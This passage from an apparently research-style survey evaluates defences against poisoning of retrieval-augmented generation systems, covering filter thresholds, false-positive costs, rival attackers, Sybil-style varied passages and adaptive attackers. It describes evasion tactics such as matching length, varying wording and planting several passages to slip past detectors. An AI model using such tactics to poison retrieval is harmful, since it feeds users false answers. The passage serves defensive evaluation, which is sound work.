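| Kumar and Sahaym's own filter | 0% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 97.4% |

Padding with made-up words changes a document's vocabulary as well as its length, so shuffled words are the cleaner control for length. Padding with ordinary sentences also changes more than length, because fluent sentences lower a document's average perplexity. Used alone, ordinary sentences would have given misleading results for perplexity and RAGuard. An earlier draft of the paper led with the perplexity result, but Kumar and Sahaym withdrew that claim when shuffled padding reversed it.

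Their own filter shows the same pattern as the 20 clean and five poisoned documents above. With shuffled padding, its AUROC was still 0.953, and it missed 32% of planted documents at a matched false-positive rate of 5%. At the threshold it used, it missed almost all of them, and the share that reached the generator rose from zero to 94%. Removing document length from the filter's inputs cut its miss rate from 99% to 3%, which is good evidence that length had caused the failure. But a different type of model, a set of decision trees with the same inputs, missed nothing, so the failure came from that particular trained filter and others need not share it.

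The TrustRAG result probably has another cause. TrustRAG looks for groups of similar documents, and padding makes the poisoned documents both longer and less alike, so this control can't separate the two effects.

A perplexity filter would also easily catch documents padded with shuffled words, so the experiment isolates a cue but does not simulate a realistic attack on a system with several filters. Removing both cues from the medical poison reduced the AUROC of Kumar and Sahaym's filter to about 0.5, but the retriever then returned only 18% of the planted documents, so most of them never reached a filter.

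The cue that matters depends on the corpus. On the medical documents, removing the question raised the filter's miss rate by about one percentage point, while matching length raised it by 98 points. On a corpus of financial documents, removing the question raised the miss rate by 42 points and matching length raised it by one. A researcher who tried only one control could draw opposite conclusions from the two corpora.

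### Choosing a threshold

If an operator knows how costly each kind of error is, the best threshold follows from a short calculation. Suppose a document has probability p of being poisoned. Keeping it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of losing a clean document. With ρ as the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false removal, the operator should remove the document when

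p ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ).

If the two errors are equally costly, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is ten times as costly, it is about 0.09.

A poison set with an obvious cue can't show whether such a rule is any good, because nearly all the scores are close to 0 or 1 and any threshold between them produces the same decisions. Kumar and Sahaym compared a fixed threshold of 0.5, the cost-based rule, and a version adjusted for trust in the source. In 12 of 26 test conditions, the three made identical decisions about every document. (In two of the 12, both errors had the same cost, so the first two rules were the same by definition.)

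Most operators don't have reliable probabilities, so many filters set the threshold from clean documents. For a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 1% of clean documents exceed. This requires enough clean documents of the right kind. DRS, a filter that compares embeddings, was meant to remove 1% of clean documents, but in an earlier draft Kumar and Sahaym's version removed 94.5% of those in the medical corpus. They had estimated how clean embeddings vary in 384 dimensions from 199 documents, which is far too few. With more documents the figure dropped to 3.5%, though the average over four corpora was still about 10%.

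The choice of clean documents matters as much as their number. Cheng and colleagues say that RAGuard takes 1,000 random texts from the database and removes any retrieved document that is more similar to the query than 97.5% of them. A retriever picks the most similar documents out of millions, so this rule should remove nearly every clean result. Yet they report a false-positive rate of 2.8% on Natural Questions, so their code presumably works differently from the description. Kumar and Sahaym instead set their version's thresholds using documents that the retriever had returned for other questions. This may partly explain why their version missed 19.1% of the poison with the question in place, while Cheng and colleagues report 3.8%.

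### What a false-positive rate means in use

A false-positive rate that looks small in a benchmark can be expensive in practice. If a share π of the retrieved documents is poisoned, the miss rate is m and the false-positive rate is f, then the share of removed documents that really are poisoned is

π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

If a detector catches every poisoned document (m = 0) and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones (f = 5%), its precision is 95% when half of the documents are poisoned, which is common in benchmarks. If only one retrieved document in 1,000 is poisoned, precision falls to 2%, so about 49 of every 50 documents it removes are clean.

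Summary scores can hide false positives. Cheng and colleagues define detection accuracy as the share of all documents, clean and poisoned, that a detector classifies correctly. For TrustRAG against prompt injection on Natural Questions, they report 100% accuracy and a 54.5% false-positive rate, which can't both be right under that definition. In nearly all of their results, the reported accuracy equals one minus the miss rate, so this figure seems to count only poisoned documents.

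False-positive rates also vary between tests of the same defence. Cheng and colleagues found that TrustRAG removed 55% of clean texts under the PoisonedRAG attack, while Kumar and Sahaym measured 12% with TrustRAG's released code. The two teams tested TrustRAG on different sets of retrieved documents, and whether a clustering filter removes a document depends on the others in the set.

### Redundancy as a cue

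For most defences, Kumar and Sahaym used their own re-implementations. They also ran the released code of TrustRAG and RAGDefender, another filter that groups similar documents, on PoisonedRAG's released passages for 100 questions. Removing the question had much less effect in these tests than on RAGuard. In the table, "ten documents" means five clean and five poisoned, and "top five" means the five of those ten that Contriever ranked highest.

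| Defence and input | Poison removed, with question | Poison removed, without question |
|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, ten documents | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| TrustRAG, top five | 99.0% | 85.0% |
| RAGDefender, ten documents | 88.4% | 83.0% |
| RAGDefender, top five | 71.4% | 59.6% |

The top-five results need careful interpretation because the question also affects retrieval. With the question, an average of 4.8 of the top five documents were poisoned, compared with 2.4 without it. Without the question, RAGDefender removed a smaller share of the poisoned documents but left fewer per query (0.97 compared with 1.37), because fewer had been retrieved. TrustRAG's 99% result doesn't show that it can tell poisoned documents from clean ones, because it removed every document for 84 of the 100 questions, and most of those had no clean document to keep.

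Both defences exploit redundancy. PoisonedRAG plants five similar passages for each question, and they remain similar after the question is removed. This similarity is a strong cue. *GuardRAG* reports that, across three attacks and three datasets, all the poisoned documents retrieved for a query fell into a single cluster in 862 of 900 cases.

Planting more documents can also make an attack harder to detect. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested detectors that look for gaps or an unusual spread in the retrieval scores and make the system decline to answer if they find one. They set the thresholds so that the system would decline about 1% of clean queries. With one poisoned passage per HotpotQA question, the detectors stopped 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's target, but with five they stopped none of 96. A single planted passage can stand out from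 the clean ones, but when all five retrieved passages are poisoned there may be no gap to find. A clustering filter is instead weak against a single planted document, because it needs several similar documents to form a group.

### How far the evidence goes

Kumar and Sahaym used four corpora of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, with 40 evaluation queries each, and one small retriever. The standard corpora hold millions of documents, so poisoned passages that don't contain the question would face more competition there. Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented seven published defences and ran the released code of only two. The paper has not been peer reviewed. A conference rejected an earlier version, and Kumar and Sahaym withdrew all of that version's results after finding errors in the code.

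They also generated most of the poison themselves from published templates. This poison was easier to detect than the original, at least with a perplexity filter, which missed only 6% of their medical poison but all of PoisonedRAG's released passages. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) likewise reports that perplexity is worse than guessing at separating fluent planted text from clean text. Detection results for the template-based poison are therefore better treated as upper bounds.

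The evidence that containment and length overlap predict detection is weaker than the evidence from the question experiment. Containment was 1.00 in all four corpora before Kumar and Sahaym removed the question, so it can't explain why detection differed between corpora. That leaves four values of length overlap, one of which reflects the fixed chunk length of the legal corpus. Kumar and Sahaym also checked 90 individual combinations of corpus, attack and defence, and the profile predicted the wrong direction for 40 of them. They claim only that the profile predicts which corpora will be easy, not how a particular defence will perform.

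Removing known cues still leaves a poison set too easy for some purposes. When an attacker adapted to Kumar and Sahaym's own filter, nearly all of the attacker's documents got past it, and Kumar and Sahaym do not recommend it as a defence.

### Several attackers with the same construction

None of these experiments had rival attackers, so the following points about contests are inferences. If several attackers use the same writing model or template, their documents may look as if they came from one source, even though they promote different answers. A clustering filter could then remove them all together, and a researcher might conclude that it works well against many attackers when it has only detected the shared model or template. A single attacker who varies the style of each document could defeat the same filter.

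PoisonArena's contests do not separate these possibilities. Adding attackers also adds methods, and therefore more kinds of retrieval wording, but GPT-4o writes the supporting text, which may give rival attackers' documents a similar style. A test with 20 planted documents could vary the number of attackers independently of the number of ways the documents are constructed.

| | One template | Four templates |
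|---|---|---|
| One attacker | 20 documents for Mount Fuji | Five documents from each template, all for Mount Fuji |
| Four attackers | Five documents each, for four different answers | Five documents each, with a different answer and template for each attacker |

If a detector's miss rate changes between the columns but not between the rows, it is responding to the construction. A complete test would also rotate the templates among the attackers, since one template may be easier to detect than the others.

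Experimenters should report containment and length overlap for each attacker, because an overall containment of 0.5 could mean that two of the four attackers always include the question and the other two never do. For clustering filters, they could also usefully report the average similarity between documents from the same attacker and between documents from different attackers. If the two averages are about equal, the text gives the filter no evidence of more than one attacker.

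## Measuring defences against several attackers

Planted documents written by one attacker for the same question support the same answer and tend to resemble each other. Documents from rival attackers may have little in common except the question. How well clustering filters work therefore depends on the number of attackers and how much they agree. The same is true of most other defences, but a change that weakens clustering filters can strengthen another defence.

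### What each defence depends on

The first stage of TrustRAG removes a suspiciously dense cluster of retrieved documents. *TrustRAG* gives two reasons for expecting planted documents to be similar: one language model writes all the texts for a question, and the attacker tunes them towards the same query. When rival attackers target the same query, the first reason may not hold, because they may use different language models. The paper uses "multiple injection attacks" to mean that one attacker plants several documents, since its threat model has one wrong answer per question.

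A single planted document does not form a dense group, so the second stage has to deal with it. In that stage, the language model writes down information from its training that is relevant to the question, compares this with the remaining documents, discards conflicting material and answers from the source it rates as more reliable. In a test on Natural Questions with one planted document per question and Mistral NeMo 12B as the generator, the first stage alone lowered PoisonedRAG's ASR from 51% to 40%, and both stages together lowered it to 11%.

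Three rival attackers with one document each would probably get past the first stage in the same way, and the defence would then depend mainly on what the model learned in training. The training data may include who plays a film character, but it can't include later events or facts that appear only in a company's files.

GuardRAG also removes suspicious clusters. *GuardRAG* acknowledges that the pattern may be too weak to detect when the retriever returns only a few poisoned documents, and that closely related clean documents can look like coordinated poison. If several attackers share a fixed number of retrieval slots, each has fewer documents retrieved, which makes its pattern harder to detect.

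RobustRAG combines separate answers from small groups of passages. Its proof holds whether or not the attackers agree, because its limit covers all malicious passages together.

A defence can also check documents for contradictions and keep the largest set that is consistent. This relies on agreement being a sign of truth, whereas a clustering filter relies on it being a sign of poisoning. Keeping the largest consistent set is safer when attackers contradict each other, and a clustering filter is safer when one attacker has planted most of the documents.

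### Ten documents and one to three attackers

Suppose the system retrieves ten documents about the highest mountain. Three say Everest and seven are poisoned. The seven may all say Mount Fuji, or two attackers may have four for Fuji and three for K2, or three attackers may have three for Fuji, two for K2 and two for Ben Nevis. The table applies three simplified rules to each case:

- Vote: each document counts as one vote.
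- Threshold: the system gives an answer only if at least four documents support it.
- Removal: the system removes the largest group that agrees, then takes a vote among the rest.

| Poisoned documents | Vote | Threshold | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Fuji | Fuji | Everest |
| 4 and 3 | Fuji | Fuji | Everest and K2 tie |
| 3, 2 and 2 | Everest and Fuji tie | No answer | Everest or Fuji |

(In the last cell, Everest and Fuji have three documents each, and the result depends on which group the filter removes.) Choosing the largest consistent set gives the same results as the vote.

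Disagreement between attackers helps the true answer in a vote. If t documents support it and attacker i has pᵢ documents, the true answer wins when

t > max(p₁, p₂, …, pₘ).

With a fourth attacker and the attackers' documents split 2, 2, 2 and 1, Everest would win with only three of the ten documents. Under the removal rule, disagreement between attackers weakens the defence. The filter leaves only true documents when there is one attacker, but it leaves K2's documents in place when there are two. Under the threshold rule, the third case produces a refusal instead of a false answer, and ASR alone would count that refusal only as a failed attack.

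A guarantee depends on the sum instead of the maximum. If the proof covers up to B malicious passages, it applies only when

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ ≤ B.

Suppose B is three. In the last row of the table, no attacker has more than three documents, so each attacker tested alone falls within the guarantee. Together they have seven, so the guarantee no longer applies. The defence may still give the right answer, but only because the attackers happen to disagree. No guarantee based on voting alone could cover seven malicious documents out of ten, since seven that agree will always outvote the other three.

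### PoisonArena's results for three defences

Chen and colleagues tested InstructRAG, RobustRAG and TrustRAG on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first with one attacker and then in random groups of two to seven.

| Attack | No defence | InstructRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87.2 / 57.7 | 88.4 / 48.1 | 75.0 / 42.5 | 80.4 / 44.8 |
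| PoisonedRAG (white-box) | 84.2 / 12.3 | 90.2 / 7.5 | 76.7 / 10.9 | 34.4 / 7.4 |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 73.8 / 7.6 | 86.8 / 5.1 | 75.8 / 4.0 | 5.2 / 3.0 |
| AdvDecoding | 49.0 / 10.6 | 56.4 / 6.0 | 67.2 / 8.6 | 4.8 / 4.1 |
| CorpusPoison | 41.4 / 6.2 | 46.8 / 2.6 | 42.6 / 6.8 | 19.8 / 5.2 |
| ContentPoison | 36.0 / 0.8 | 18.0 / 0.0 | 23.3 / 0.1 | 8.1 / 1.7 |
| GARAG | 7.0 / 0.6 | 5.6 / 4.3 | 1.2 / 0.2 | 4.6 / 1.2 |

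Chen and colleagues write that the defences "consistently reduce ASR", but with one attacker, InstructRAG raises ASR for five of the seven attacks and RobustRAG raises it for three. They suggest that InstructRAG's approach stops working when most of the retrieved documents are poisoned and persuasive. These conditions are also unfavourable to RobustRAG, because a single strong attacker fills nearly all five places, so almost all the separate answers it aggregates come from poisoned passages. These tests are far outside the limits that RobustRAG's proofs assume.

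Of the three defences, only TrustRAG lowers the success rate of every attack when it is used alone, but it is usually less effective against groups. It eliminates 93% of black-box PoisonedRAG's successes when that attack is alone and 61% in random groups. For AdvDecoding the reduction falls from 90% to 61%, and for CorpusPoison from 52% to 16%. GASLITE is the main exception, with a reduction of 8% alone and 22% in groups. These results cast some doubt on Chen and colleagues' explanation that TrustRAG works well because poisoning creates contradictions, which several attackers magnify.

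This pattern fits the worked example, in which rivals weaken a filter that removes one group of similar documents. Another possible cause is that a few of the model's own mistakes happen to match a target answer. TrustRAG can't prevent those mistakes, and they make up a larger share of the successes when success rates are as low as 3%. The random-group results also contain unexplained inconsistencies, so the paired tests would need repeating with TrustRAG before anyone relied on the difference.

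### Why lower rates per attacker are not enough

A defence can lower every attacker's success rate while increasing the share of replies that contain a false answer. Suppose two attackers each succeed in 40% of replies, always the same ones, because the system gives both false answers together, as in "Fuji or K2". A defence then makes the system choose one answer, and each attacker succeeds in a different 30% of replies. Both success rates have fallen, but the share of replies containing a false answer has risen from 40% to 60%.

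Chen and colleagues' table does not include total attack success. If all group sizes are equally likely, the published rates put it between 37% and 61% without a defence and between 29% and 43% with TrustRAG. TrustRAG probably reduces total attack success, but the ranges overlap, so confirming this would require the actual totals.

The competitive coefficient θ compares attackers with each other, so it does not measure how well a defence protects users. With InstructRAG in place, GASLITE becomes stronger relative to its rivals (its θ rises from 1.69 to 2.92) but less harmful to users (its success rate in groups falls from 58% to 48%).

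The table also lacks the share of correct answers, both under attack and without one. This share matters because InstructRAG may be replacing some planted answers with other mistakes. Wrong answers that belong to no other attacker count as successes for GARAG, and its success in random groups rises from 0.6% to 4.3% under InstructRAG and to 4.0% with newly paraphrased questions.

### Seven defences against one attacker

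In RAG Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator and one attacker at a time, and reported how often the answers were correct. The defences include paraphrasing, which rewords the question before retrieval, AstuteRAG, which merges the retrieved texts with the model's own knowledge, and norm filtering, which removes text whose embedding has an unusually large norm.

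The first three columns of figures are averages of the published results for the benchmark's seven attacks that aim to produce a false answer.

| Defence | ASR | Correct | Neither (at least) | Correct with no poison retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 14% | 8% | 99% |
| Paraphrasing | 79% | 12% | 9% | – |
| InstructRAG | 50% | 45% | 5% | 98% |
| AstuteRAG | 52% | 40% | 8% | 95% |
| RobustRAG | 27% | 43% | 30% | 84% |
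| Perplexity filtering | 78% | 14% | 8% | 96% |
| Norm filtering | 78% | 14% | 8% | 96% |
| TrustRAG | 4% | 71% | 25% | 82% |

RobustRAG has a much lower attack success rate (ASR) than InstructRAG, but the two give users about as many correct answers. With RobustRAG, nearly a third of the replies are neither correct nor what the attacker wanted.

The last column comes from the tests of Phantom, an attack whose documents never reached the top five on this corpus, so it gives a rough measure of accuracy without an attack. Paraphrasing has no figure there because it changes the query, which may change what the retriever returns. TrustRAG and RobustRAG lower accuracy by about 15 points or more. The comparison somewhat favours the undefended system, because Zhang and colleagues had already left out questions that it declined to answer.

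Perplexity and norm filtering have almost no effect, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that detection is largely ineffective. They explain that a knowledge base mixes texts from many sources, so no single threshold separates poisoned texts from clean ones. Papers that report near-perfect filtering usually test newer filters, often on poison with an obvious cue that these two filters don't check for, such as a copy of the question or an unusual length.

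The benchmark was also a poor test of norm filtering. It uses cosine similarity, so attackers gain nothing from longer embeddings, and there may be no unusual norms to detect.

TrustRAG's first stage is also a filter, and TrustRAG had the lowest ASR of all, so the results support a conclusion only about perplexity and norm filtering, not about filtering in general. They also don't establish that TrustRAG is good at telling poisoned text from clean. Zhang and colleagues read its logs and found that the first stage often removed all the retrieved texts, even when every one was clean.

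### Accuracy without an attack

A system that discards everything it retrieves can still score well if the language model already knows the answers. The next table, from *TrustRAG*, gives accuracy without an attack, again with Mistral NeMo 12B.

| System | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without retrieval | 57% | 70% | 70% |
| RAG without a defence | 78% | 69% | 82% |
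| InstructRAG | 73% | 65% | 83% |
| RobustRAG | 54% | 57% | 72% |
| TrustRAG | 78% | 69% | 82% |

Retrieval does not help this model on Natural Questions. TrustRAG scores 69% there and 67% under a PoisonedRAG attack, as one would expect if it ignored every document. This may be why the paper finds no loss of accuracy on Natural Questions, while Zhang and colleagues find a substantial loss with a different generator and different questions.

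HotpotQA is a better test because retrieval adds 21 points. TrustRAG keeps all of that gain, which is good evidence that it doesn't always discard useful documents. RobustRAG loses all of it and scores slightly below the model without retrieval. An evaluation of a defence needs this no-retrieval baseline and questions on which the baseline does poorly. Questions about recent events would work well and would also test TrustRAG's second stage when the model has no knowledge of its own to rely on.

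### One attacker with many identities

Someone who publishes through several accounts can make it seem that independent sources agree. Lee and Kim (2026) study this in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* with six passages per question, all written to support the same false answer in different words. The benchmark has 2,982 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA with accepted sets of passages. The systems retrieve ten passages from a Wikipedia corpus of 21 million.

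Lee and Kim classify every reply as correct, hijacked, abstaining or drifting. For the mountain question, "Everest" is correct, "Fuji" is hijacked, "Unknown" is abstaining, and any other answer, such as "K2", is drifting. They measure these outcomes under three conditions: without an attack, with the six passages added to the corpus, and under "forced exposure". In forced exposure, the generator always receives six planted passages, two for the correct answer and two for each of two other answers. This removes differences in retrieval, so it isolates how the generator handles the conflict.

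The table shows the results for two of their five generators with one of two retrieval systems.

| Generator and condition | Correct | Hijacked | Abstaining | Drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, no attack | 46.7% | 1.2% | 20.4% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, attack | 34.9% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, forced exposure | 18.9% | 21.2% | 36.0% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, no attack | 44.9% | 0.5% | 27.0% | 27.6% |
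| GPT-OSS 120B, attack | 32.8% | 15.1% | 19.3% | 32.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, forced exposure | 18.4% | 21.0% | 19.5% | 41.0% |

Under forced exposure, the two generators have almost the same ASR and accuracy, but Qwen abstains far more often and GPT-OSS drifts more often. This difference matters to users, who can see when a model refuses but not when its answer is wrong. Part of the gap comes from the test itself, because GPT-OSS hit the output length limit on 14% to 23% of questions and Lee and Kim count those replies as drifting.

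Under attack, 47% to 66% of replies abstain or drift, and ASR and accuracy don't distinguish between the two. The attack doesn't cause most of these replies. Their combined share is lower with an attack than without one in all ten combinations of generator and retrieval system, and for Qwen it falls from 52% to 47%. Strict scoring also inflates drift, because it counts a correct answer in an unexpected form as wrong. When one of the researchers checked 250 drifting replies from the test without an attack, about 15% contained the correct answer.

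Comparing answers to the same question with and without an attack avoids much of this problem. Lee and Kim take the questions that a generator answered correctly without an attack and record how it answers them under forced exposure.

| Generator | Still correct | Hijacked | Abstaining | Drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 26% | 31% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23% | 21% | 46% | 10% |
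| GPT-OSS 120B | 29% | 27% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 27% | 39% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22% | 22% | 41% | 15% |

For Qwen2.5 72B, 12% of the previously correct answers drift, half the overall drifting rate under forced exposure. An experimenter could evaluate a defence in the same way, by taking the questions that an attack had hijacked and counting how many answers become correct, turn into refusals or change to another false answer.

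Varied wording also makes the passages more persuasive. On 500 questions with Qwen2.5 72B, six near-identical copies hijacked 4% of replies under forced exposure, while six varied passages hijacked 23%. The copies still did damage, mostly by making the model abstain or drift. The effect of variety may be smaller for other generators or for passages whose variety falls between these two sets. However, the attack may be somewhat stronger than the main results indicate, because in an audit of 100 sets of passages, 24 fell short of the strict standard for supporting the false answer, and hijacking was 3.6 points higher on the rest.

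With several attackers, a benchmark needs to count "hijacked" replies separately for each target answer. Otherwise, an experimenter who knows only about the target "Fuji" would record a reply of "K2" as drifting when a rival attacker had succeeded. Lee and Kim's scoring also classifies a reply that names both the correct answer and the target by whichever comes first. That is too crude for contests between attackers, where replies that mention several answers may be common.

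### What a defence test should vary

A benchmark could extend Lee and Kim's forced exposure to rival attackers without changing the amount of poison. The six planted passages could all support one answer, or be split evenly between two or three. The two correct passages and the two others would stay the same.

The experimenter would also vary the total number of planted passages, for example from zero to eight out of ten. A test with none measures accuracy without an attack. Adding more shows where the defence begins to fail and whether disagreement between attackers moves that point. For clustering filters, the writing style should also vary independently of the number of answers. The experimenter then needs to repeat the whole test with ordinary retrieval, because forcing planted passages into the results includes some from weak attackers that the retriever would not have selected.

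The attackers' aims should vary too, since a defence that prevents false answers well may be poor at preventing refusals. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, RobustRAG had a lower ASR than InstructRAG against all seven attacks aimed at a false answer. But against a planted instruction to refuse, the ASR was 53% with RobustRAG and 7% with InstructRAG. If one attacker promotes Fuji and another wants no answer at all, a defence that declines whenever documents disagree gives the second attacker what they want. Abstaining is therefore safe only if nobody is trying to cause it, and the experimenter has to report it separately from correct answers.

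### Attackers who know the defence

Chen and colleagues kept each attack's original settings when they added the defences, so none of their attackers had adapted to TrustRAG or the other defences. Their results therefore show how the defences perform against existing attacks. Once a defence is public, attackers can study it and change their documents, so its success rate against the old attacks becomes an optimistic estimate of how well it will perform.

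The attacker's change can be simple. In Lee and Kim's test, a filter that compared the words in planted passages caught every set of near-identical copies but none of the varied sets. A filter based on embeddings caught 86% of the varied sets while wrongly flagging 1.8% of pairs of genuine passages on the same topic. When it caught 99% of the varied sets, it wrongly flagged 12% of those pairs. An adapting attacker also defeated Kumar and Sahaym's own filter.

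A fair test gives at least one attacker a full description of the defence and enough time and computing power to respond to it. With several attackers, the experimenter can compare results when no attacker has adapted to the defence, when one has, and when all have. If only one has adapted and the defence removes every other attacker's documents, the adapted attacker has no rivals left, and total attack success may be higher than without the defence.
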